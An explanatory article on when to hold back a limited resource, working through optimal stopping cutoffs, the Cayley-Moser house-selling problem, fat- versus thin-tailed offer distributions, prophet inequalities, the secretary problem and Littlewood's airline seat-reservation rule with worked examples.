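# When to hold back a limited resource for later: cutoff rules under a finite budget

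## The problem of a limited stock and many chances to use it

Sequential resource allocation is the problem of deciding when to use a limited stock as opportunities arrive one after another. The stock may be seats on a flight, posts in a firm, doses of a vaccine or money in a relief fund. The decision maker must accept or refuse each opportunity before seeing the next, and a unit used now is unavailable for a better opportunity later. Operations researchers call the general version the dynamic and stochastic knapsack problem. In the form that Arlotto, Kuo and Xie study in *Reoptimization in the dynamic and stochastic knapsack problem* (2026), a person with a bag of fixed size learns how much room each arriving item takes and must accept or refuse it permanently.

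In 1875 Arthur Cayley posed a puzzle about drawing tickets from a lottery urn and deciding when to stop. *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (Gnedin, 2026) identifies it as the first problem of its kind. Cayley solved small cases by backward induction, working out the best choice at the last draw and reasoning back from there. In 1956 Leo Moser replaced the tickets with random numbers from a continuous range, and his version makes the logic easiest to see.

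### One unit, two periods

Suppose someone holds one unit and can use it to accept either an offer today or another tomorrow. Today's offer expires tonight. Tomorrow's is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100, and after that the unit is worthless. Keeping the unit for tomorrow is therefore worth 50 on average, so the holder should accept today's offer if it is above 50. This amount is the cutoff, the smallest gain for which it is worth using a unit now.

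Suppose today's offer comes from the same 0 to 100 range as tomorrow's. A holder who takes the first offer averages 50. A cutoff of 50 raises the average to 62.5, because the holder accepts today's offer half the time, collecting 75 on average, and otherwise waits for tomorrow's offer, which averages 50. Someone who could see both offers in advance would take the larger and average 66.7.

The holder who averages 50 follows a spend-as-you-go policy, using a unit on every worthwhile opportunity until none is left. Computer scientists call this policy greedy; *The Competitive Ratio of Threshold Policies for Online Unit-density Knapsack Problems* (2019) uses the term for accepting any item that still fits. The 66.7 is the hindsight optimum, the gain of a chooser who saw all opportunities beforehand. Probability theorists often call that chooser a prophet, as Gnedin does. Nobody can reach the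 hindsight optimum in practice, but it is a ceiling for measuring policies, and a policy's shortfall from it is called regret. Here the cutoff recovers three quarters of the difference between 50 and 66.7.

### What a unit costs to use

The holder's position at any moment is described by capacity (the number of units left) and the horizon (the number of periods or opportunities left). The marginal value of capacity is how much the expected future gain falls if the holder has one unit fewer. In the example, the expected future gain is 50 with the unit and zero without it, so the marginal value is 50. In general, using a unit is worthwhile if the gain now exceeds the marginal value of capacity.

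In *An Introduction to Revenue Management*, a tutorial on how firms ration what they sell, van Ryzin and Talluri (2005) call the same quantity the displacement cost. They write V(x) for the highest expected gain over the remaining time with x units in stock. Using a unit now reduces that future value by V(x) − V(x − 1), so the present gain must exceed this difference.

A holder with one unit who accepts 30 today gives up an average of 50 tomorrow, for an expected loss of 20. Comparing an offer with zero is correct only when using a unit now does not prevent a later use. Suppose the holder has two units, with one offer today and one tomorrow. Only one unit can be used tomorrow, so the other has a marginal value of zero, and even an offer of 3 today is worth taking. Refusing a positive gain makes sense when units are scarce relative to the number of chances to use them.

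### When the shape of the offers matters

When only one more offer will come, a risk-neutral chooser, who cares about the expected gain and not its spread, needs to know only that offer's average. Consider three prospects for tomorrow: a certain 50, an offer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, and a long shot that pays 500 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. All three average 50, and the holder must take whatever tomorrow brings, so today's cutoff is 50 in each case. A cautious chooser would settle for less when tomorrow's offer is uncertain. For example, someone who values money by its square root should accept anything above about 44 today if tomorrow's offer is the uniform one.

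With a third day, two offers are still to come after today's, and the holder will use a cutoff of 50 tomorrow. If offers are uniform, tomorrow's is above 50 half the time and averages 75 when it is. The other half of the time, the holder refuses it and expects 50 from the last day. Waiting is therefore worth an average of 62.5, which becomes today's cutoff. *Optimal Stopping*, a set of lecture slides that follows Thomas Ferguson's textbook, has the same result as 5/8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each later offer is a certain 50, the extra day adds nothing and the cutoff stays at 50. If each is the long shot, the cutoff is a tenth of 500 plus nine tenths of 50, or 95.

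All three results fit one formula. When the two later offers come independently from the same distribution with average m, today's cutoff is

m + ½ · E|X − m|,

the average plus half the typical distance of an offer X from that average. Uniform offers lie 25 from their average on average, which adds 12.5; the long shot lies 90 away and adds 45. Spread raises the cutoff because the holder can refuse a bad draw and keep a good one. The price of this is a high chance of disappointment. A holder who turns down a sure 90 for two tries at the long shot follows the rule correctly and ends up with nothing 81% of the time. Risk neutrality is easier to defend for an airline with thousands of flights than for a family with one house.

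The cutoff also depends on how many offers are still to come and how many units are left. With one unit and uniform offers, it is 62.5 when two more offers are to come, 50 when one is, and 0 at the last offer. A larger stock lowers the cutoff. With two offers to come, two units are worth 100, since the holder can accept both offers, and one unit is worth 62.5. The second unit adds only 37.5, so a holder of two should accept anything above 37.5 today. Van Ryzin and Talluri illustrate the effect with 30 seats and fares of $100, $75 and $50. The seller accepts all three fares while more than 22 seats remain, only the $100 and $75 fares from 22 seats down to 13, and only the $100 fare for the last 12.

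A decision maker who recalculates in this way uses an adaptive cutoff, while one who sets a number at the start and never changes it uses a fixed cutoff. Arlotto and colleagues compare the two for a bag of size 1 and T items with random sizes between 0 and 1. The aim is to pack as many items as possible, and the cutoff is the maximum size to accept. When T is large, both cutoffs pack about √(2T) items on average, but the number packed varies more under the fixed cutoff, with a variance of about 0.454 · √(2T) compared with 0.333 · √(2T) under the adaptive one. For 20,000 items, both pack roughly 200, with a standard deviation of 9.5 items under the fixed cutoff and 8.2 under the adaptive one.

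### Thin and fat tails

A holder with one unit has a higher cutoff when more offers lie ahead, and that cutoff depends more on how common very large offers are. A distribution has a thin tail if very large values become rare at least as fast as under an exponential distribution, where each increase of a given size cuts the share of values still above it by the same factor. Adult height is the usual example. *Height in inches for males 20 years and over*, a table from a US survey of 1988 to 1994, gives a median of 69.1 inches, with only one man in twenty above 74.0. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the height of the tallest adult man on record as 4.8 times that of the shortest.

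A distribution has a fat tail if the chance of exceeding x falls only in proportion to x^(−α), where α is called the tail exponent. A smaller α means a fatter tail. Each doubling of x, rather than each fixed increase, cuts the remaining share by the same factor. City sizes behave roughly like this. According to the figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Population Growth Holds Steady in Midsized Cities Amid Widespread Slowdown* (2026), 39 American cities have at least 500,000 residents, 12 have at least a million, four have more than two million and one has more than four million, so each doubling leaves about a quarter to a third of the cities. Three quarters of the country's 19,483 cities and towns have fewer than 5,000 people, while New York has 8,584,629, or 30% of the combined population of the twelve largest cities.

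Estimates of the exponent vary. Newman's fit to US cities above 40,000 people in the 2000 census implies a tail exponent of 1.30 (he reports the density exponent, 2.30, which is higher by one). Igoshin, Makarov and Morozov (2026), in *Universal power law and condensation of wealth or population*, pooled the 40 largest cities of each of 53 countries, left out each country's largest, and found a density exponent of 2.10, which gives a tail exponent of 1.10. Bergs (2026), in *A bend point analysis tool*, notes that the power law holds only for larger cities, while the sizes of smaller ones follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. A lognormal tail is neither thin nor fat in the senses defined here, because it falls more slowly than an exponential and faster than any power.

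A small change in the exponent α can change the cutoff a lot. The average of a power law is α/(α − 1) times its minimum value. If offers followed a power law from 10 upwards, the cutoff with one offer to come would be about 43 at an exponent of 1.30 and 110 at 1.10. At 1 or below, the average is infinite, and a risk-neutral chooser would refuse every finite offer. Newman's estimates for the intensity of wars and of solar flares are in that range. Any actual set of records has a finite average, but Newman points out that it is a poor guide to the next set, because one huge value can change it completely. A cutoff based on past averages is unreliable for the same reason.

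### What favours holding and what favours spending

Small changes to the two-period example show how far the cutoff can move.

| Change to the example | Cutoff today |
|---|---|
| No change | 50 |
| Tomorrow's offer ranges from 0 to 200 | 100 |
| The holder has a second unit | 0 |
| The unit has a one-in-five chance of spoiling overnight | 40 |
| Tomorrow's offer has a one-in-five chance of never coming | 40 |
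| A new unit has an even chance of arriving before tomorrow's offer | 25 |
| Today's gain grows by 10% by tomorrow | 45.5 |

Holding back makes more sense when better chances will come later, when the stock is small, and when losses grow faster than the shortage. To illustrate the last condition, suppose a town needs two units of water on each of two days but has only two units in all. If it uses both today, it has no shortage today and is short by two tomorrow. If it keeps one as a reserve, meaning a unit deliberately withheld from present use, it is short by one on each day. If damage is proportional to the shortage, the two plans are equally bad. If damage equals the square of the shortage, the total is 4 when the town uses both units today and 2 when it keeps one in reserve.

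Four things favour spending a unit rather than holding it: spoilage, replenishment (new units arriving during the horizon), gains that compound, and an uncertain end. Spoilage and an uncertain end affect the cutoff in the same way, because the holder gets nothing whether the unit is lost or the next offer never comes. Compounding can also favour holding. If the unit is money that earns 10% overnight while the holder waits, the cutoff rises from 50 to 55.

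Practical problems mix these features, but each of the eight below mainly illustrates one or two. Selling a single house by a deadline isolates the effect of the tails of the offer distribution. *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers* (Katriel, 2025) treats a similar problem. Airlines keep seats for late passengers because the customers who pay most tend to book last. A firm filling several posts from a stream of applicants has many units and many chances, so it is the natural case for comparing fixed cutoffs, adaptive cutoffs and hindsight. Challenges to umpires in baseball and tennis use up a unit only when they fail, and match records allow players' decisions to be compared with the best cutoff. Reservoir managers save water for droughts, when damage grows faster than the shortage, and rain refills their stock. During the Covid-19 vaccination campaigns, health authorities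 had to decide whether to hold back second doses while new deliveries were on their way. The US Disaster Relief Fund, the federal government's main account for disaster aid, must cover rare and enormous claims, and Congress can add money to it. Charitable funds choose between giving now and giving later with no fixed horizon, so investment returns, compounding benefits and the chance that the fund will not last all affect the decision.

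## Selling one house: the cutoff and the tails of the offers

A seller has one house and must sell it by a fixed date. Buyers come one at a time, and each names a price that the seller must accept or refuse on the spot. Refused buyers do not come back, and a seller who has refused everyone else must take the last offer. Probability theorists call this the Cayley-Moser problem. As in the two-period example, the best cutoff is the price the seller can expect by waiting.

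### From lottery tickets to a recursion

Cayley's lottery player draws a ticket and either keeps its value or draws again from the remaining tickets, up to an agreed number of draws. *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* (Ferguson, 1989) reproduces Cayley's solution for four tickets worth £1, £2, £3 and £4. One draw is worth £2.50 on average. With two draws, the player should keep a 3 or a 4 but draw again after a 1 or a 2, when the remaining tickets average £3 and £2.67 respectively. This raises the expected value to 38/12, or £3.17. With three draws, the player should draw again even after a 3, since two more draws from the tickets 1, 2 and 4 are worth £3.17 on average. The expected value is then 85/24, or £3.54. With four draws, the player can keep drawing until the 4 turns up.

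Each draw in Cayley's lottery changes what is left in the urn, so the player has to keep track of which tickets have gone. Moser's version approximates a lottery with a very large number of tickets numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. His draws are independent, so the cutoff depends only on how many draws remain.

For the house, let v(n) be the expected sale price when n offers are still to come and the seller decides as well as possible. With one offer to come, the seller must take it, so v(1) is the average offer. With n to come, the seller sees the next offer X and can either take it or go on with n − 1 to come, which is worth v(n − 1). The seller gets whichever is larger:

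v(n) = E max(X, v(n − 1)).

The same number is also the cutoff, so a seller with n more offers to come should accept the current one if it is at least v(n).

A small rearrangement makes the recursion easier to use. The larger of X and v equals v plus the amount by which X exceeds v, or plus nothing if it does not. One more offer therefore raises the cutoff by the average excess of an offer over the present cutoff. Lustri, Sofronov and Entwistle (2019), in *On Asymptotics of Optimal Stopping Times*, write this as

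v(n + 1) = v(n) + ∫ P(X > x) dx,

where the integral runs from v(n) upwards. In other words, the rise in the cutoff is the area under the tail of the distribution above the current cutoff. Everything that follows comes from how fast that area shrinks.

### Three sellers with the same average offer

Suppose three sellers each face offers that average 1, with 1 standing for, say, £300,000. The first seller's offers are uniform between 0 and 2. The second's follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. The third's follow a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, with a tail exponent of 2 and a minimum of 0.5. For each, the area above a cutoff v is easy to calculate.

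| Offers | Chance that an offer exceeds x | Rise in the cutoff from one more offer |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 − x/2 | (2 − v)²/4 |
| Exponential | e^(−x) | e^(−v) |
| Pareto | 0.25/x² | 0.25/v |

With one offer to come, the cutoff is v(1) = 1 for all three sellers. With two to come, the cutoffs are 1 + 1/4 = 1.25 for uniform offers, 1 + e^(−1) = 1.37 for exponential offers and 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 for Pareto offers. With three to come, they are 1.25 + 0.75²/4 = 1.39, 1.37 + e^(−1.37) = 1.62 and 1.25 + 0.25/1.25 = 1.45. Repeating this step gives the cutoffs for four or more offers.

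| Offers to come | Uniform | Exponential | Pareto, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 1.62 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 1.55 | 1.98 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 2.53 | 2.39 |
| 15 | 1.80 | 2.87 | 2.88 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 4.64 | 7.14 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 6.91 | 22.39 |

The fat-tailed Pareto distribution produces the highest cutoff when many offers are to come, but not when few are. With up to 14 offers, a seller should hold out for more if the offers are exponential than if they are Pareto, because a seller with few chances gains mostly from moderately good offers, and the exponential distribution has more of those. An exponential offer exceeds 2 about 13.5% of the time, and a Pareto offer only 6.25% of the time. Pareto offers become the more common ones above about 4.3. One in 400 Pareto offers exceeds 10, compared with one in 22,000 exponential offers.

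The exponential cutoff is furthest above the Pareto cutoff with five offers to come, when the difference is 0.21. After that, each additional offer raises the Pareto cutoff more than the exponential one, and the Pareto cutoff is higher from 15 offers on. When many offers remain, doubling their number adds about 0.69 to the exponential cutoff and multiplies the Pareto cutoff by about 1.41. For uniform offers, doubling the number halves the distance between the cutoff and the highest possible price.

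The same contrast appears when the seller has no deadline. Ferguson describes a family of problems, known by names such as house hunting and selling an asset, in which the seller pays a cost for every offer and can wait as long as that seems worthwhile. The future then looks the same after every refusal, so the best cutoff never changes. It is the price at which the average excess of one more offer just equals its cost. If each offer costs 0.01, the cutoff is 1.8 for uniform offers, 4.6 for exponential offers and 25 for Pareto offers. The seller with Pareto offers would on average refuse about 2,500 buyers and spend 25 on finding them, then sell for an average of 50. Few houses get 2,500 offers. (A seller who discounts the future also has a constant cutoff, a case that matters more for charitable funds.)

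### How many acceptable offers to expect

Kennedy and Kertz (1991), in *The Asymptotic Behavior of the Reward Sequence in the Optimal Stopping*, proved a general result about how high the cutoff should be when many offers are to come. Multiply n by the chance that a single offer beats v(n). The product is the average number of offers, out of n, that would beat the seller's opening cutoff. As n grows, it approaches

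- 1 for offers with an exponential-type tail, a group that also includes the lognormal distribution;
- 1 − 1/α for fat tails with exponent α, provided α is above 1;
- 1 + 1/b for offers with an upper limit, where b describes how quickly offers thin out near that limit. For uniform offers b is 1.

The limits for the three sellers are therefore 2 for uniform offers, 1 for exponential offers and 0.5 for Pareto offers with an exponent of 2. With 100 offers the actual figures are already 1.88, 0.97 and 0.49.

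When offers follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, the seller should start with a cutoff so high that all the offers will probably fall short of it. With many offers, the chance that none beats the opening cutoff is about 61%, compared with 37% for exponential offers and 14% for uniform ones. The high cutoff is worthwhile because a Pareto offer that beats it is, on average, twice as large as the cutoff, whereas an exponential offer that beats its cutoff exceeds it by only 1 on average, however high the cutoff is.

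The result for Pareto offers follows from the recursion in a few lines. Let m be the minimum offer and p the chance that an offer beats the cutoff v, so that p = (m/v)^α. The area under the tail above v is v·p/(α − 1), which means that one more offer raises the cutoff by a fraction p/(α − 1). Now look at 1/p, which equals (v/m)^α. When v rises by a small fraction, 1/p rises by α times that fraction. One more offer therefore raises 1/p by

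(1/p) · α · p/(α − 1) = α/(α − 1).

The p cancels, so each additional offer adds the same amount to 1/p. After n offers, 1/p is about n·α/(α − 1), so n·p is about 1 − 1/α. By the same steps, each offer adds 1 to 1/p in the exponential case and 1/2 in the uniform case, so n·p approaches 1 and 2 respectively.

Solving for the cutoff gives

v(n) ≈ m · (n·α/(α − 1))^(1/α),

which Lustri and colleagues also obtain, by treating the recursion as a differential equation. For an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 0.5, the formula gives 7.07 with 100 offers to come, against the exact 7.14.

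The cutoff depends on the exponent even if the average offer stays the same. With an average offer of 1 and 100 offers, the cutoff is about 7 when the exponent is 2, 25 when it is 1.3 and 53 when it is 1.1.

### How long the sale takes and what it brings

Real sellers do not know how many offers they will get. In Katriel's model, buyers arrive at random moments at a known average rate, and the seller knows how much time is left. If the deadline passes without a sale, the seller in his main examples takes the next offer, whatever it is. Random arrival simplifies the mathematics because the cutoff changes smoothly and has an exact formula for all three distributions. If r is the expected number of offers in the time left, the cutoff is 2 − 4/(r + 4) for uniform offers, ln(r + e) for exponential offers and √(r/2 + 1) for Pareto offers. For 100 expected offers, the cutoffs are 1.96, 4.63 and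 7.14, almost exactly the same as for a fixed number of offers.

Katriel's formulas also give the time to a sale and the distribution of prices, which the recursion alone does not provide. The table applies the formulas to a selling period in which the seller expects 100 offers.

| | Uniform | Exponential | Pareto, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the period used | 35% | 51% | 68% |
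| Chance of selling above the opening cutoff | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance of reaching the deadline unsold | 0.1% | 2.6% | 14% |

As the selling period gets longer, the average share of it that passes before the house sells approaches 1/3 for uniform offers, 1/2 for exponential offers and α/(2α − 1) for Pareto offers with exponent α. The Pareto share rises towards 1 as α falls towards 1.

The sale price also varies far more when offers have a fat tail. Its standard deviation is 0.06 for uniform offers, 1.4 for exponential offers, and infinite for Pareto offers with an exponent of 2 or less. In the Pareto example, the average price is 7.14, but half of sellers get less than about 5.35, and one in ten gets less than 1, the average offer on the first day.

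*The Cayley-Moser problem* takes the stream of buyers as given, but a real seller influences it by setting an asking price. In *The Home Selling Problem*, the homeowner chooses a list price and reconsiders it every week, and a higher list price brings fewer buyers. The solution still has a cutoff for each week, the lowest price the owner should accept, and the paper estimates the model from the complete sale histories of 780 homes in England. Buyers may also wait after being refused. If every refused offer stayed open at no cost, the seller would see all the offers and take the best.

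A seller who can keep one buyer waiting recovers most of what they lose by having to decide before seeing later offers. *Two Choice Optimal Stopping* (Assaf, Goldstein and Samuel-Cahn, 2018) studies a chooser who may accept two values and keep the better one. For n uniform offers between 0 and 1, the seller's price falls short of 1 by about 2/n on average with one choice and about 1.165/n with two. A seller who saw all the offers before choosing would fall short by about 1/n.

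### When the average is infinite

The results for fat tails require an exponent above 1. At 1 or below, the average offer is infinite and so is every cutoff, so the seller refuses every offer until the last and has to take that one.

This is bad advice. Suppose the exponent is 1 and the minimum offer is 0.5, so that half of all offers are below 1 and one in fifty is above 25. A seller who gets 100 offers and waits for the last has a 2% chance of selling for more than 25, while a seller who takes the first offer above 25 has an 87% chance. Expected value can't be used to choose between these policies because it is infinite for both, as it is even for taking the very first offer. The recursion leads to waiting only because every step compares a finite current offer with an infinite expected value from continuing.

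One reply is that gains have a cap M, either because no buyer can pay more or because the seller has no use for more money. If offers above M count as M, the average is finite again. With an exponent of 1 and a minimum of 0.5, the cutoff with one offer to come is 4.3 when the cap is 1,000 and 7.8 when it is a million. With ten offers to come, the two cutoffs are 24 and 55. The seller needs only a rough idea of the cap, since multiplying it by a thousand roughly doubles the cutoff. With a fatter tail, the cap matters much more. At an exponent of 0.5, the cutoff with one offer to come rises from 44 to 1,414 between the same two caps, so it depends mainly on the seller's guess at the cap.

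A similar reply is that offers follow the power law only up to some maximum M and never exceed it. Truncating the range this way gives slightly lower cutoffs than a cap (3.8 instead of 4.3 in the example with M = 1,000) and has the same weakness.

Risk aversion avoids the need to guess a limit. Suppose the seller values money by its logarithm, so that going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 100 to 200. The logarithm of a Pareto offer follows an exponential distribution, shifted by a constant, whatever the exponent. The risk-averse seller therefore faces the exponential problem again, and the cutoff is

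m · e^(w(n)/α),

where w(n) is the exponential cutoff from the table above. For an exponent of 1 and a minimum of 0.5, this is 6.3 with ten offers to come and 52 with 100. At an exponent of 2, it is 1.8 with ten offers and 5.1 with 100, while a risk-neutral seller would hold out for 2.4 and 7.1. The result is finite for every power law. What it costs is that the seller must state how much extra money is worth at each level of wealth, and a different curve gives a different cutoff. With square-root values, for example, the average is finite only if the exponent is above 0.5.

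### How close a seller can get to hindsight

A prophet inequality guarantees that a seller who decides as offers arrive will get, on average, at least a certain share of the hindsight optimum, which for one house is the average of the highest offer. Goldenshluger, Malinovsky and Zeevi (2026), in *Optimal single threshold stopping rules and sharp prophet inequalities*, summarise the main ones. If the offers are independent but may come from different known distributions, the best policy gets at least half of the hindsight optimum. If they also all come from the same distribution, it gets at least about 0.745 of it.

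An example with two offers shows that the factor of one half cannot be improved. The first offer is always 1. The second is 100 with probability 1/100 and 0 otherwise. The seller averages 1 whether they take the first offer or wait for the second. Someone who could see both offers in advance would take the 100 when it came and the 1 otherwise, averaging 1.99.

These guarantees are for the worst-case distribution. The seller can do better on particular distributions, and how much better depends largely on the tail. The table gives results for the three earlier sellers, each with exactly 100 offers.

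| With 100 offers | Uniform | Exponential | Pareto, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight optimum | 1.98 | 5.19 | 8.87 |
| Share gained with the adaptive cutoff | 99% | 89% | 80% |
| Share gained with the best fixed cutoff | 98% | 85% | 75% |

Livanos and Mehta (2024), in *Minimization I.I.D. Prophet Inequality via Extreme Value Theory*, calculate what happens to the adaptive cutoff's share as the number of offers grows without limit. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample, much as the central limit theorem describes averages. The limiting share depends only on the tail. It is 100% for bounded offers and exponential-type tails. For fat tails, with g = 1/α, it is

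(1 − g)^(−g) / Γ(1 − g),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This recovers a result of Kennedy and Kertz by a shorter route. An exponent of 2 gives 79.8%. The lowest value is about 77.6%, at an exponent near 1.45, and below that the share rises again, to 84% at an exponent of 1.1. With such fat tails, most of the hindsight optimum comes from enormous offers, and the seller, who is holding out for a very high price, recognises and takes those too.

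The 77.6% guarantee is higher than the general guarantee of 74.5% because Livanos and Mehta fix the distribution first and then let the number of offers grow. The general guarantee holds even if someone picks the worst possible distribution for the exact number of offers.

When there are many offers, taking the second best instead of the best loses a larger share of the price if the offers have fat tails. Among exponential offers with mean 1, the best exceeds the second best by 1 on average, however many offers there are. With 100 offers they average 5.19 and 4.19, and the gap becomes a smaller share of the best as the number of offers grows. Among Pareto offers with an exponent of 2, the second best averages half as much as the best, regardless of the number of offers.

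Even with a thin tail, the seller's share of the hindsight optimum approaches 100% slowly. With exponential offers, the seller still misses about a tenth of the optimum after 100 offers, because the missed share shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of offers. Measured in money, this seller's regret levels off at about 0.58, while regret for the seller with Pareto offers rises from 1.7 with 100 offers to 5.6 with 1,000. Goldenshluger and colleagues note that regret can be arbitrarily large when offers have no upper limit, which is why most guarantees are stated as a share of the hindsight optimum. For offers between 0 and 1, regret can be guaranteed not to exceed 0.25, or about 0.11 if all the offers come from one distribution.

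### When the seller does not know the distribution

The seller needs to know the distribution of the offers to calculate any of these cutoffs. A seller who knows nothing about it can still rank each offer against the earlier ones. In the secretary problem, an employer wants the very best of n applicants and can only rank those seen so far. The solution is to pass over the first 37% or so of the applicants, then take the next one who is better than everyone in that group.

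Ferguson gives the short calculation behind the 37%. Suppose the employer passes over the first fraction x of the applicants, and the best applicant comes at a later point t, also measured as a fraction of the whole sequence. The rule picks this applicant if the best of those before t was among those passed over, which has a chance of x/t. Integrating x/t from t = x to t = 1 gives a chance of success of −x ln x. This is highest when x is 1/e, or about 0.37, where the chance of success is also 1/e.

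A house seller can use the same rule on prices. *Prophet Inequalities for Independent Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution* (Correa, Dütting and colleagues, 2018) shows that the rule earns at least 1/e of the hindsight optimum whatever the distribution, because it has at least a 1/e chance of picking the highest offer. The paper also proves that no rule can guarantee more, even though the seller sees actual prices and earns something from an offer that is not the highest.

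Correa and colleagues prove this using a distribution that, for 100 offers, has a million ordinary values and a jackpot at least a million times larger than any of them. Each offer has one chance in 10,000 of being the jackpot. The jackpot turns up in only about 1% of sequences, but it is so large that almost the whole hindsight optimum comes from it. A seller who recognised the jackpot would wait for it, but one who does not know the distribution cannot tell whether a new highest offer is the jackpot or just the largest ordinary value so far. For any rule, Correa and colleagues find a set of values on which the rule's decision about a new highest offer barely depends on the price, and they build the ordinary values and the jackpot from that set. The seller then faces the secretary problem and succeeds with a chance of about 1/e.

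Correa and colleagues also consider a seller who has already seen some offers from the same distribution. If n offers are to come, a number of past offers that is small compared with n does not improve the guarantee. With n − 1 past offers, a simple rule guarantees 63%. The seller uses the highest past offer as the cutoff for the first new one. After each refusal, the seller adds the refused offer to the list, deletes one at random, and uses the highest remaining offer as the next cutoff. With a number of past offers proportional to n², the guarantee comes as close as one likes to the 74.5% of a seller who knows the distribution.

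The 1/e guarantee holds for every distribution. Goldenshluger and Zeevi (2019), in *Optimal Stopping of a Random Sequence with Unknown Distribution*, study how well a rule based on ranks can do when the tail is better behaved. Their rule aims for any of the k best offers instead of the single best. When k and the number of offers are both large, the chance of missing the top k is about 0.717^k, which would be under 4% for k = 10. A larger k makes success more likely, but the seller may accept a lower price. If k grows slowly as the number of offers increases, the rule's share of the hindsight optimum approaches 100% for bounded offers and exponential-type tails, even though the seller never learns the distribution.

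For fat tails, Goldenshluger and Zeevi prove that no rule approaches 100%, even one designed with full knowledge of the distribution. A seller who doesn't know the distribution loses more, because a few offers contain little information about the tail. In a Pareto distribution, the top 1% of offers account for 10% of the average offer at an exponent of 2, 35% at 1.3 and 66% at 1.1. A seller who has seen ten offers has a 90% chance of having seen none from the top 1%. At an exponent of 1.1, the other 99% of offers average only 35% of the true average, so the seller would usually think the market much poorer than it is and set the cutoff too low.

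Studying ordinary offers more closely does not solve the problem, because the tail need not be related to them. Suppose offers in one market follow an exponential distribution up to 4.3 and a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 above that. This mixed market matches a purely exponential one for 98.7% of offers, but with 100 offers to come, the best cutoff is about 7.3 in the mixed market and 4.6 in the exponential one. Ten past offers would all be below 4.3 about 87% of the time, and the seller could not then tell from them which market it was.

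## Airline seats kept for late passengers

The owner of a house has one unit to sell and does not know what the next buyer will offer. An airline has many identical seats and sets its own fares, but does not know how many people will pay the higher fare. In the early 1970s BOAC, a forerunner of British Airways, offered cheap "earlybird" fares to passengers who booked at least 21 days before departure. According to the survey *Revenue Management* (McGill and van Ryzin, 1999), these fares could fill seats that would otherwise fly empty, but if BOAC sold too many of them, it would have to turn away late passengers willing to pay full fare. Holding back the same percentage of seats on every flight would not work, because booking patterns varied with the fares, the season, the day of the week and the time of day.

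Ken Littlewood of BOAC presented a solution at an airline research symposium in October 1972. His paper, *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings* (reprinted in 2005), introduced the idea that an airline should maximise the revenue from each flight instead of the number of passengers.

### Littlewood's rule

Suppose a flight has two fares, 100 and 250. Every discount passenger books before any full-fare passenger, nobody cancels, and the number of full-fare passengers, D, does not depend on how many discount seats the airline sells. The airline has y seats left when a discount passenger asks for one. Selling it brings in 100 for certain. If the airline refuses, it keeps y seats for full-fare passengers instead of y − 1, and the extra seat earns 250 only if at least y of them come. On average, the extra seat is worth 250 · P(D ≥ y), which is called the marginal value of capacity. The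 airline should sell the discount ticket only if 100 is more than this value.

Let D follow a bell curve with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Seats left | Chance that at least this many full-fare passengers come | Value of keeping the last of these seats |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16% | 40 |
| 33 | 38% | 96 |
| 32 | 42% | 105 |
| 30 | 50% | 125 |
| 20 | 84% | 210 |

The airline should sell discount tickets until 32 seats are left and then stop. In general, it should keep a reserve of y seats, where

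P(D ≥ y) = low fare / high fare.

If seats were divisible, the reserve in the example would be about 32.5.

Neither the size of the plane nor the number of discount passengers appears in the formula. Banerjee, in *Capacity-based Revenue Management*, a set of lecture slides, shows why by calculus. Let b be the most discount tickets the airline will sell on a plane with C seats. Raising b slightly changes revenue at the rate

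P(at least b discount passengers come) · [low fare − high fare · P(D ≥ C − b)].

Demand from discount passengers affects how much expected revenue changes when the airline reserves one more seat, but not whether it rises or falls. Reserving the seat raises expected revenue if the full fare, multiplied by the probability that a late passenger will buy that seat, exceeds the discount fare. With the same fares and late demand, a plane with 200 seats should therefore have the same reserve of 32 as a plane with 100.

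On a plane with 100 seats and plenty of discount passengers, a spend-as-you-go policy sells every seat at the discount fare of 100 and earns 10,000. The hindsight optimum averages 14,500, because an average of 30 full-fare passengers each pay 150 more. Littlewood's reserve earns about 13,530. Small errors in the reserve lose little revenue. Reserving 30 seats, the average number of full-fare passengers, earns only about 30 less than Littlewood's reserve, while reserving 20 earns about 740 less.

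### How uncertainty moves the reserve

The number of seats to reserve is a quantile of full-fare demand. The probability that demand stays below it is 1 minus the ratio of the discount fare to the full fare. With fares of 100 and 250, the ratio is 0.4, so the reserve is the 60% quantile. McGill and van Ryzin point out that the two-fare case is essentially the newsvendor problem, in which a trader must decide how many newspapers to stock before knowing how many will sell. An empty reserved seat loses the airline 100, and turning away a full-fare passenger loses it 150. Because the second loss is larger, the airline should reserve more seats than the median number of full-fare passengers.

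Greater uncertainty moves the reserve further from the median, in whichever direction the fares already point.

| Fares | Standard deviation 10 | Standard deviation 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 250 | 32.5 | 35 |
| 125 and 250 | 30 | 30 |
| 150 and 250 | 27.5 | 25 |

If demand is symmetric, more uncertainty enlarges the reserve only if the discount fare is less than half the full fare. When the discount fare is 150, leaving a seat empty costs the airline more than selling it early and losing a full-fare passenger, so a less certain forecast is a reason to sell more seats early.

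Both standard deviations are realistic. According to McGill and van Ryzin, the standard deviation of demand for a fare class ranges in practice from a quarter of the mean to more than the mean. If passengers booked independently at a steady average rate, their number would follow a Poisson distribution, which has a standard deviation of only 5.5 when the mean is 30.

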